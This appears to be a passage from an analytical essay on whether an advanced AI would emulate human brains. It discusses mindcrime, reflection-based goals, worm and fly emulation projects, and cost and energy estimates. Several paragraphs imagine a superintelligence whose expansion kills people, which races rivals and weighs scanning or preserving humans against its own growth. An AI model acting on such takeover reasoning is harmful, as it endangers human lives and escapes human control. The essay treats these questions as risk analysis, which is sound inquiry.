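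In each case, the AI could create people while thinking about them. Arbital gives the example of learning that you exist only because a superintelligence is working out how life might develop on a planet like Earth, and that it is about to shut you down for not producing useful information. This would be mindcrime on the scale of a civilisation. But it would not usually involve emulating a human brain, because the people in most of these models would be aliens, and the AI has no alien brain to scan.

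The AI probably wouldn't need to know what the aliens feel, either. Suppose it has detected signs of a civilisation a thousand light years away and has to decide how heavily to defend a group of stars. It needs to know how fast the aliens' ships can travel, how much energy they control and whether they tend to attack. Physics limits the first two. Instrumental convergence gives a rough answer to part of the third, because it suggests that the aliens will want resources. If two theories about what the aliens feel predict the same behaviour, the AI would defend the stars the same way under either, so it would gain nothing by finding out which is true.

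A civilisation that has built its own superintelligence may be even less worth simulating person by person. The AI would mainly have to predict that superintelligence, and its builders' feelings would matter only if they had shaped its goals, for example by making it keep promises or punish cruelty. The AI might simulate the evolution of many species to estimate how often evolved species build AIs that keep promises. Human minds would be useful here because humans are the only AI-building species it can study directly, but it could learn much of what it needed from human history and biology.

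Detailed simulation could also be dangerous for the AI. A sufficiently good model of a hostile superintelligence might itself be a hostile superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks that only an AI with an extreme level of safety assurance should consider distant civilisations in much detail. A cautious AI would therefore have a selfish reason to keep its models crude. Bargains with its possible simulators, however, could give an AI a reason to store or run particular humans even if it would learn nothing from them.

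### Goals defined by what people would conclude

Some AI safety researchers have proposed giving an AI a goal that refers to human judgement instead of a fixed list of values. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would try to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, wherever those wishes agreed. In 2012 Paul Christiano formalised a related idea, indirect normativity. He suggested describing a particular person's brain precisely, then imagining that person in a simulated environment with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they needed. The AI's goal would be whatever that person finally wrote down.

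Proposals like these give an AI an unusually direct reason to emulate people, because they define the right answer as the one that certain people would reach. A mind that reasons better than those people can't replace them if it reaches a different answer. The most literal way to find out what someone would conclude after a thousand years of thought is to run an emulation of them for that long.

But the AI can use a goal without completing the calculation that defines it. Someone who needs only the last digit of 3,847 × 9,216 can multiply 7 by 6, get 42, and know that the digit is 2. Similarly, the AI could be nearly certain that the woman would not, on reflection, want it to poison the rivers. It would need a better prediction of her only when the choice between two close options depended on her conclusion. Even then it could often wait, choose an option that kept both possibilities open,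 or ask living people.

The goal could also count against emulation. If an AI's goal depended on what an idealised Yudkowsky would want, the AI would have to respect his likely objection to being simulated when deciding how to find that out. Arbital warns against excusing such simulations as temporary, since an AI could do enormous harm while still working out which of its computations to avoid. If the people whose judgement defined the goal would have welcomed emulation, the same reasoning would permit it.

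### Emulations as a record of human values

A more modest proposal is to emulate a few people and study them. Researchers who wanted to give an AI human values could then examine the emulated minds instead of relying on what people say about themselves.

The 2026 memo that separates scanning from functionalization argues that emulating people for their judgement would add little during the transition to advanced AI. Human emulations would probably arrive after such AI, too late to inform the most important early decisions. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values and moral reasoning from human writing. Researchers can also interview living people and run experiments on them without destroying their brains. If studying the brain's reward systems reveals anything useful about values, it will probably do so long before anyone completes an emulation. Human values also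 vary, so one emulation might be unrepresentative, and a better sample would require fatally scanning more people.

The memo expresses particular doubt about using emulations to find out what people would conclude after long reflection. It puts the likely top speed at about five times human speed, so a thousand years of thought would take two centuries. Over such a long time, small errors in the rules for learning and memory could also change the person.

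The argument about living people is strong, but it overlooks that researchers could repeat an experiment on an emulation without it remembering the earlier attempts. Suppose they want to know whether a man's view of euthanasia depends on which argument he hears first. Once he has heard both, they can't make him forget them. Trying different orders on different people would give them an average, but not how much this man's view depends on the order. With an emulation, they could try every order from the same saved state. If his answer changed with the order, they would have reason not to treat any one answer as his settled judgement. A language model could imitate the experiment, but its answers would be reliable only if it had already learned how he forms opinions.

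This is a real advantage, but the experiment needs only a few people and perhaps a few hours of each person's time. It also raises a moral problem, since every run may create another conscious person who exists only to answer a question. An AI could reasonably try living volunteers and surrogate models first and keep emulation for disagreements those methods couldn't settle.

The argument about timing is weaker for an AI that has already secured its position. The memo covers only the early transition and allows that emulations might be desirable in the longer run. An AI that expected to act for millions of years could wait two centuries for an answer about its final goal, and a small improvement in that answer might affect everything it did afterwards. By then, many of the people whose judgement it wanted might be dead, and stored scans could hold information about them that was missing from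 their writings.

More time to think doesn't make the answer easier to check. If a harmless scan left the original alive, researchers could compare the emulation with its original for an hour or a year, but no human has ever thought about anything for a thousand years. If the emulated woman ended up with values that everyone today would find repellent, the AI would have to decide whether she had discovered something or her mind had slowly gone wrong, with no original to compare her with.

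## What has been emulated so far in worms, flies and mice

Researchers have built models of the brains of worms, young fish and flies, and of small pieces of mouse brain. They can already compare these models with living animals of the same species, but nobody has yet built one that does everything the animal does.

The table shows the data available for emulation. The last column comes from Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) and includes only recordings that distinguish individual neurons.

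| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 2% |

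### The worm

Biologists published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986 after some fifteen years of work. They spent much of that time tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. The map combined parts of five worms. Later teams have mapped about ten more worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

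Critics of brain emulation often ask why nobody has made a convincing digital worm after forty years with this map. The difficulty is finding out what the real neurons do. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists its body into loops, so even the best recordings of moving worms follow less than a third of the neurons. Computing power isn't the obstacle. Schons calculates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

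OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let current into a cell), so it used values from other species for the rest. BAAIWorm, a more advanced model that a Chinese team introduced in 2024, simulates 136 of the 300 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles, in a simulated environment that sends signals back to the neurons. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others values from neurons with similar functions. Then they adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms.

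The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does. When the team removed the connections between neurons, it moved forward less well, so those connections contribute to its movement. But matching the recorded correlations is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the team chose their strengths to produce that match. The strengths also stay fixed while the model runs, so BAAIWorm can't learn that a smell means food, as a real worm can.

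In a 2023 experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, none of the worm simulations includes neuropeptides.

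### The fly

The fruit fly has provided better evidence that wiring can predict function. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, then at Berkeley, and his colleagues built a working model from it the same year, using very little other information.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how they did it. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold, the same leak and the same delay. They set the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* as

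w_ij = k × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits other neurons, and k is one constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. A connection with 20 synapses is therefore always four times as strong as one with 5.

The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The model's firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. This is impressive with so few adjustable numbers. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent during the feeding test so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model couldn't fly, court or learn. Flies may also be unusually well suited to this kind of model. Mineault notes that brain wiring is much alike from one fly to the next and determines much of what flies do, while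 learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

### Did Eon upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a model with more than 125,000 neurons. The model exchanged signals with a fly body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, wrote that the fly showed "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

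Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a University of Washington team posted a counterexample, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026). The team connected a simulated fly body to a worm's connectome. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm network, whose connections stayed fixed. A second, artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers trained this second network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the body like a real fly.

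The creature walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking on six, and the network must have learned to walk during training. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without being accurate about its biology. The journal eLife published the paper with reviews in August 2026, rating the evidence for this basic claim "solid" but asking for more extensive analysis. An earlier virtual fly makes this conclusion plausible. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) describes how scientists at the Janelia research campus and Google DeepMind used AI to make a simulated fly walk and fly without running a connectome.

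The sphinx doesn't prove that Eon's fly worked the same way. Eon used a real fly's wiring, and Shiu's tests suggest that such wiring predicts some real activity. But the FlyWire map that Eon built on covers only the brain. It leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs, so Eon's engineers had to supply that link in some other way. A video of walking can't show how much of the behaviour came from the connectome. A better test would be to replace the connectome with a scrambled one, or to delete neurons whose loss has a known effect on living flies, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress", which is nearer the mark than "uploaded". (Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues,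 owns shares in Eon.)

On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Cambridge University and Google published the missing link, a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Within days people had connected it to video games, including Doom and Minecraft. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies". In one demonstration the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said the fly had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, much as in the sphinx.

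*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), one of these projects, ran all 166,700 neurons on an ordinary gaming graphics card, using the settings from Shiu's model. The simulation ran at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs.

### The mouse

Researchers don't yet have a wiring map of a whole mammalian brain to emulate. The largest dense map of mouse brain comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of neurons in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the wiring of the same piece. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

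According to Schons, checking one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At 40 hours each, the 120,000 neurons would take 4.8 million hours, or about 2,400 person-years of full-time work. PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google released in 2025, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce the work to 30 person-years, roughly what the female fly's brain took.

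Even a perfect map of this cube wouldn't be enough to emulate a mouse, because many of the cube's neurons get their signals from elsewhere in the brain. Modellers have so far simulated only brain regions. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle described a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of visual cortex. The Blue Brain Project, which started in 2005, published a model of 4.2 million rat neurons. Both groups had to estimate most of the connections from partial data. As of late 2025, nobody had put a rodent brain model in control of a simulated body.

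### Eighty-six billion neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model that matched the human brain in number of neurons (86 billion). It ran on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. They simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which works out to ten hours of computing. The chips spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another.

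The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI shows the large bundles of fibres between regions but not which neuron connects to which, so the team had to guess those connections. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The resulting network was the size of a human brain, but it could not have contained the researcher's memories, because nobody had measured the synapses that store them. Zanichelli and colleagues use a definition under which even a minimal emulation needs an accurate connectome. Shiu's fly model comes much closer to meeting that definition, though it has less than 1/600,000 as many neurons.

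### Why more computing doesn't help

These cases support the 2025 report's main finding that brain models are "severely data-constrained". Faster chips would run the existing worm and fly models faster, but they wouldn't correct the wrong numbers or supply the missing ones. For mammals, computer memory and the links between chips are also obstacles.

A connectome doesn't supply those numbers by itself. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Recordings of the neurons' activity may not determine these either. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and each time they do, neuron C receives an input of 10 units. A might contribute 8 and B 2, or each might contribute 5, and the recordings would look identical. Models based on these two splits would make different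 predictions for when A fires alone. If A has four times as many synapses onto C as B has, the split of 8 and 2 is more likely, but only if all the synapses are about equally strong.

To settle it, an experimenter has to make A fire alone and watch C. Researchers have proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expect to require thousands of hours of experiments. Having wiring and activity data from the same animal also helps. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during nine tasks and then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, although Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper.

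In larger brains most neurons lie too deep for these methods, so modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Some encouraging evidence suggests they can. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons in part of a zebrafish's brainstem and built a very simple model of how the fish holds its gaze. The model used one fish's wiring and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Nobody knows whether this would work for a circuit shaped by years of personal experience, and Schons calls the approach speculative.

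### Learning

The slow rules by which synapses change are even harder to work out, because recordings are too short to reveal much about them. In one large study of worms, each session lasted 16 minutes, about a thousandth of the animal's two-week life. Models leave out protein synthesis, which matters even in small animals. A zebrafish larva that is startled repeatedly eventually stops reacting, and the long-lasting form of this habituation depends on protein synthesis.

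A fair test is at least possible in small animals. Researchers could train a worm to prefer a smell, give a model the same experience, and compare the two a day later. If they matched across many kinds of learning, that would be good evidence that the model's learning rules were right. None of the leading worm and fly models can be tested this way.

Researchers haven't agreed that a model must pass this test. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation that doesn't have to learn, but Schons, a member of that group, says in his own essay that any viable emulation must include hormones and changes in wiring. The lower standard might be enough for predicting what someone will do in the next few seconds, but not for a person who hoped to go on living as an upload.

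### What a capable AI would still have to do

AI has already made parts of this work much faster. Jain and Lichtman argue in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and predicting what circuits do. According to 凤凰网's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had a simulated fly based on the male fly connectome flying in Minecraft two days after the connectome was published. Mapping the connectome had taken ten years, including 44 person-years of proofreading.

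A more capable AI could eliminate the proofreading and design better experiments, but someone or something would still have to raise the animals, stimulate their neurons and slice their brains. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has tracing, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of many steps and each step depends on the one before. An AI with thousands of laboratories could run experiments in parallel, but it would still have to wait two weeks to see how a worm's brain changes over two weeks. It could skip the experiment only if it could simulate the molecules involved accurately enough, which nobody can do yet.

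Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish is three to eight years away. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with as much detail as possible in these small animals, to find out which details a model needs. Until somebody does that, an AI planning to emulate a person wouldn't know before destroying the brain whether a wiring diagram was enough or it also had to record hundreds of kinds of molecule.

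## Calculations of what a human emulation would cost

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, but engineers can choose a level of detail and calculate the computing power and memory it would require. To find the number of arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), they multiply the number of neurons and synapses by the operations each one needs per simulation step, then by the number of steps per second. They also calculate how much memory the model needs, because the computer must have quick access to the current state of every synapse.

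Zanichelli and colleagues made this calculation for two models. In the simpler one, neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, much as in Shiu's fly. The more detailed one treats each neuron as five connected compartments and lets synapses tire with use and recover. Updating one of these neurons takes about 345 operations and updating a synapse takes about 8, and the computer does both 10,000 times per simulated second. For a brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the totals are

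neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

so the synapses account for about 98% of the work. Even the detailed model leaves out glial cells, the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons, and the slow changes by which a brain forms lasting memories.

### From synapses to chips

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* first estimates that the detailed model would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, since each manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of work. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, several times what the model needs. That makes the task look easier, but the chips reach that speed only when they multiply large, regular grids of numbers, as AI models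 do, and a brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for the circuits that do this.

The memo then adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would slow the chips so much that the emulation would need 400,000 to a million of them. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would run 10 to 50 times faster overall, and using less precise numbers would double that speed. After these changes, the emulation needs the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

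At that point, the number of chips needed depends on memory. The synapses' state takes up three to five petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The memo concludes that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips and uses 20,000 as its central figure.

The memo's author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the estimates and the writing, and credits it with the appendices that contain the detailed calculations. Most of the multiplication is easy to check and comes out right. For memory, three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and five would fill 62,500, but the lower figures of 10,000 and 20,000 assume that engineers can also delete a large share of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work after that, or whether the person would keep all her memories. Without this assumption, the central estimate would double.

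The software is another reason for caution. The Fudan University team's simple human-scale model ran at 1/120 of real speed on 14,000 chips. The memo assumes more capable chips, but its 20,000 chips would have to run a much more detailed model 120 times as fast to reach real speed. At the Fudan model's speed, emulating one hour of a person's life would take five days.

### The price of an hour

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Renting 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

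An emulation could recover some of this by thinking faster than a person, but the memo estimates a limit of about five times human speed. All the chips must finish one step, which covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, before any of them can start the next. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves time to exchange signals with other chips. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update alone. Hanson's ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would need quite different hardware.

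An hour of an emulated person's work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a living professional. A leading AI model needs about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) to write a 2,000-word document, which cost a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours of thinking time. According to the memo, the emulation would cost about a million times as much as the AI model.

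Those are market prices. An AI that owned its chips wouldn't pay rent, but it couldn't use them for other work while they ran the emulation. By the memo's estimate, the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model at once. An AI that wanted a better factory layout would have reason to emulate an engineer only if it valued that engineer more than all those copies of a system like itself.

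An early AI might not be able to get enough chips. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. All of them together could emulate about 2,000 people, and 1% of them could emulate about 20.

### Matching a brain and copying one

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reached a much lower number because he asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks by any method, not just by emulating it. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI might match people. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

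The detailed emulation's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Much of the gap comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. Researchers commonly estimate what the tasks require by counting the signals that arrive at synapses and allowing a few operations for each. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one signal a second, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows about six operations per signal. The detailed emulation performs 80,000 operations per second on every synapse, whether or not a signal arrives. If the program skips idle synapses, the gap shrinks to between 300 and 1,000 times, and most of the remaining computation tracks the voltages inside each neuron.

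Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough to build another across the same river. A better design might use far fewer, but an emulator has to reproduce the old bridge. Carlsmith also doesn't count consciousness or personal identity as part of a task, except where they affect what someone does. A program that produced the engineer's layouts as well as she does would meet his standard even if it had nothing else in common with her.

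So the gap is a rough measure of how much more computing hardware an AI would need to emulate a human brain than to just get the same work done. It is very rough, because Carlsmith says there is no consensus on the science and that his numbers "should be held lightly". He also assumes that memory is plentiful, while the memo's chip count is determined by memory. Still, the AI systems built since then fit his estimate well. At the H100's speed on brain models, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 15 chips, and according to the memo, one copy of a frontier model occupies 8 to 16. The match is partly luck, because AI models can use the chips' faster circuits.

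In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that an upload would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which is close to the figure for the detailed model before any savings. He assumed a thousand calculations for every signal through a synapse, to cover interactions within the neuron's branches. The agreement only weakly supports either number, since both depend on a guess about how much detail matters.

### Scanning one brain

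To emulate a person, an AI would first have to scan a brain. The memo uses an estimate that 20 electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Schons gets a similar figure by multiplying the expected cost of the first mouse connectome by a thousand. Schons expects later human connectomes to cost tens of billions of dollars each, because the microscopes would already exist.

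The memo's lower estimate of about $4 billion depends on swelling the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Scanning a human brain this way would take about 900,000 microscope-years with the ordinary microscope researchers have used, or 16,000 with a newer design that works 56 times faster. Each instrument costs around $250,000 or less. Nobody has yet combined the faster optics with tissue swollen enough to trace every connection, but if that engineering succeeds, the scan might cost $4 billion.

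More biological detail would raise the price. Antibodies that light up particular proteins can show four to six kinds at a time, and each further round of staining means imaging the whole brain again. If an emulation required the positions of 100 proteins, and technicians could image five at a time, they would need 20 rounds, raising the cost proportionally to about $80 billion.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that uncompressed images of a human brain at this resolution would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, so images of about a dozen brains would fill all the digital storage in the world. Existing compression methods can reduce this by a factor of 128. Converting the images to a wiring diagram would save far more space, but an AI that didn't yet know which details mattered would be unwise to delete the originals.

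The memo is sceptical that a superintelligence could avoid all this with a scanner that works on a living brain, though it says its author didn't try very hard to think of one. Light scatters in deep tissue, and MRI signals become too faint at small scales. The memo also suggests that getting petabytes of data out of a living brain would require an extraordinary data rate, which is less convincing. It puts the wiring information at about two petabytes, and sending that out over a year would take around 540 million bits per second, about the speed of a good home internet connection. It looks much harder to get a sensor to each of 170 trillion synapses without harming the person, and to have it identify what is there, than to send out the results.

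### At least a year of laboratory work

According to the memo, if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and immediately made emulating a human brain a priority, it would still spend months waiting for living cells to mature. Each batch of neurons grown to learn the brain's slow rules would take one to three months. The AI would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. The memo's estimate is 3 to 12 months for this stage, 2 to 4 months to scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's, and another 2 to 4 months to scan a person.

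These stages mostly have to happen one after another, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo calls six months very optimistic and over a year more realistic. A careful AI might also try emulating a monkey first.

The AI couldn't have both the short schedule and the low price. The $4 billion scan uses 16,000 microscopes for a year, with 1,000 to 2,000 people or the equivalent in robots to prepare the tissue. Finishing the scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, costing over $10 billion. With the cheaper scan, the whole project would take roughly one and a half to two and a half years. The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however much the AI spends.

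Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to find the rules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, a small addition to the cost of the scan. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheaper scan. An AI could simulate the molecules instead of growing the cells, but with present methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. A superintelligence might find much better algorithms, so simulation is probably its best chance of shortening the work. According to the memo, it would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the answer.

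Schons, who assumes no such breakthrough in AI, estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest. He adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer, and that it would emulate a generic brain, not copy a particular person's.

### Must a copy use more energy than the original?

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, has proposed a general rule about such costs. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, conjectures that simulating a complex system in any serious way takes more energy than the system itself uses:

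e(sim(*x*)) > e(*x*)

where *x* is the system and e is the energy. How much more depends on how faithful the simulation is, and in his experience each extra 1% of accuracy costs much more than the last.

His main example is the worm *C. elegans*. He estimates that simulating its nervous system takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times the 0.004 joules the living worm uses. The 9 joules come from his earlier estimate for a simple simulated robot with a neural network about the size of the worm's. A biologically detailed simulation would use more. He also mentions that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee did during a two-hour match. AlphaGo wasn't a copy of Lee's brain, so this shows only that computers of the time were inefficient.

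The memo's emulation easily fits the conjecture. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Cooling and networking would add to that.

But the conjecture describes current machines and is not a law of physics. Weather services simulate hurricanes with a tiny fraction of a hurricane's energy because they leave out nearly everything about individual water droplets. An emulation can likewise leave out whatever doesn't affect how neurons behave. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a calculation by Sandberg that Carlsmith reports implies that 20 watts at body temperature is enough for about 10²² erasures a second. If each arithmetic operation erased fewer than about 10,000 bits, an emulation running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could in principle use less power than a brain. No existing computer comes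 close to that efficiency, but a superintelligence with thousands of years to improve its hardware might.

Even if Winfield is right, his rule wouldn't prevent an AI from emulating everyone. A living person uses about 100 watts, so all of humanity uses less than a trillion watts, about a twentieth of what its machines use. An AI with a star's energy could use many times that amount and still have most of the energy left.

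### Eight billion people

Suppose an AI decided to emulate all 8.2 billion people alive, using the memo's central figure. It would need

8.2 × 10⁹ × 14 megawatts ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts

and about four million times as many chips as the world has. Humanity used about 539 exajoules of energy in 2010, by Winfield's figure, which is an average of 17 trillion watts. The emulations would draw more than 6,000 times that, or about two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI confined to this planet could hardly run them even if it wanted nothing else, and the waste heat would be a serious problem.

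The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An AI that captured all of it could run emulations of everybody on three parts in ten billion of that power, so a year of emulation would use about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output.

Better hardware would reduce these figures, and a need for finer biological detail would raise them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists some of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a more detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the chemistry inside them. The table assumes that the memo's emulation needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that power use rises in proportion to computing.

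| Assumption | Power per person | Power for 8.2 billion people | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's central figure | 14 MW | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hardware 1,000 times more efficient | 14 kW | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ W | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Hardware as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 1.6 × 10¹¹ W | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Detailed electrical behaviour (10²² FLOP/s) | 140 GW | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
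| Chemistry inside the cells (10²⁵ FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.1 × 10²⁴ W | 0.3% |

If hardware were as efficient as the brain, emulating everyone would take about 1% of the power humanity used in 2010, so an AI could do it without leaving the Earth. If an emulation had to include the cells' chemistry and hardware didn't improve, one person would take eight times the power humanity used in 2010, and everyone together would take a noticeable share of the Sun's output. Sandberg and Bostrom's most extreme estimate, for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules, is 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The Sun's entire output couldn't power one such emulation on today's chips. According to Carlsmith, people at a workshop on emulation mostly expected the right level of detail to lie between the first and last rows of the table, though they had come because the subject interested them.

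Hardware may also improve more slowly for emulations than for other programs. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent one. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold, and a brain model depends heavily on memory. The memory shortage might be easier to fix than it sounds, because the memo's 20,000 chips would have more processing power than the emulation needs. A chip with twice the memory and the same power consumption would halve the emulation's electricity use.

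### Scan now or lose the chance

The same emulation would therefore take far more resources than an AI with only a few data centres could spare. An AI that controls a star could run it using a negligible share of its resources, but it would still need a reason to do so.

The AI can wait until it is rich to run an emulation, even a million years after the scan, but it has to scan the brain before the tissue decays. If its expansion across the Earth is going to kill people, it has to scan them while it is still competing for factories and electricity. Scanning everybody with the memo's cheaper method would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ microscope-years, or 13,000 years with ten billion microscopes.

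An AI could postpone most of that by preserving the brains and building its microscopes later, when resources were plentiful. This would also give it time to find out which molecules it needed to record. Preserving a brain would take far less early effort than scanning it, but it works only if the preserved tissue keeps the necessary information, and the neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were divided on whether it does.

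Using resources early to preserve people also slows an AI's growth, though perhaps not by much. Suppose an AI's resources double every year until it has captured the Sun's output, and it uses 1% of its initial resources to preserve people. It then reaches every later stage about five days late, and loses about five days of the Sun's output. An AI that cared slightly about people might accept that loss, though one racing a rival might not. An AI that only suspected the brains might someday be useful would have to judge whether that chance justified the loss.

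## How AI systems in use model people without emulating brains

An emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, after a scan costing billions, according to the 2026 memo. Researchers and companies already predict people with surrogate models that contain no copy of anyone's brain. These systems show how well cheap substitutes work, but they are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would want, because humans decided to build them and had no emulations to use instead.

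### Agents built from interviews

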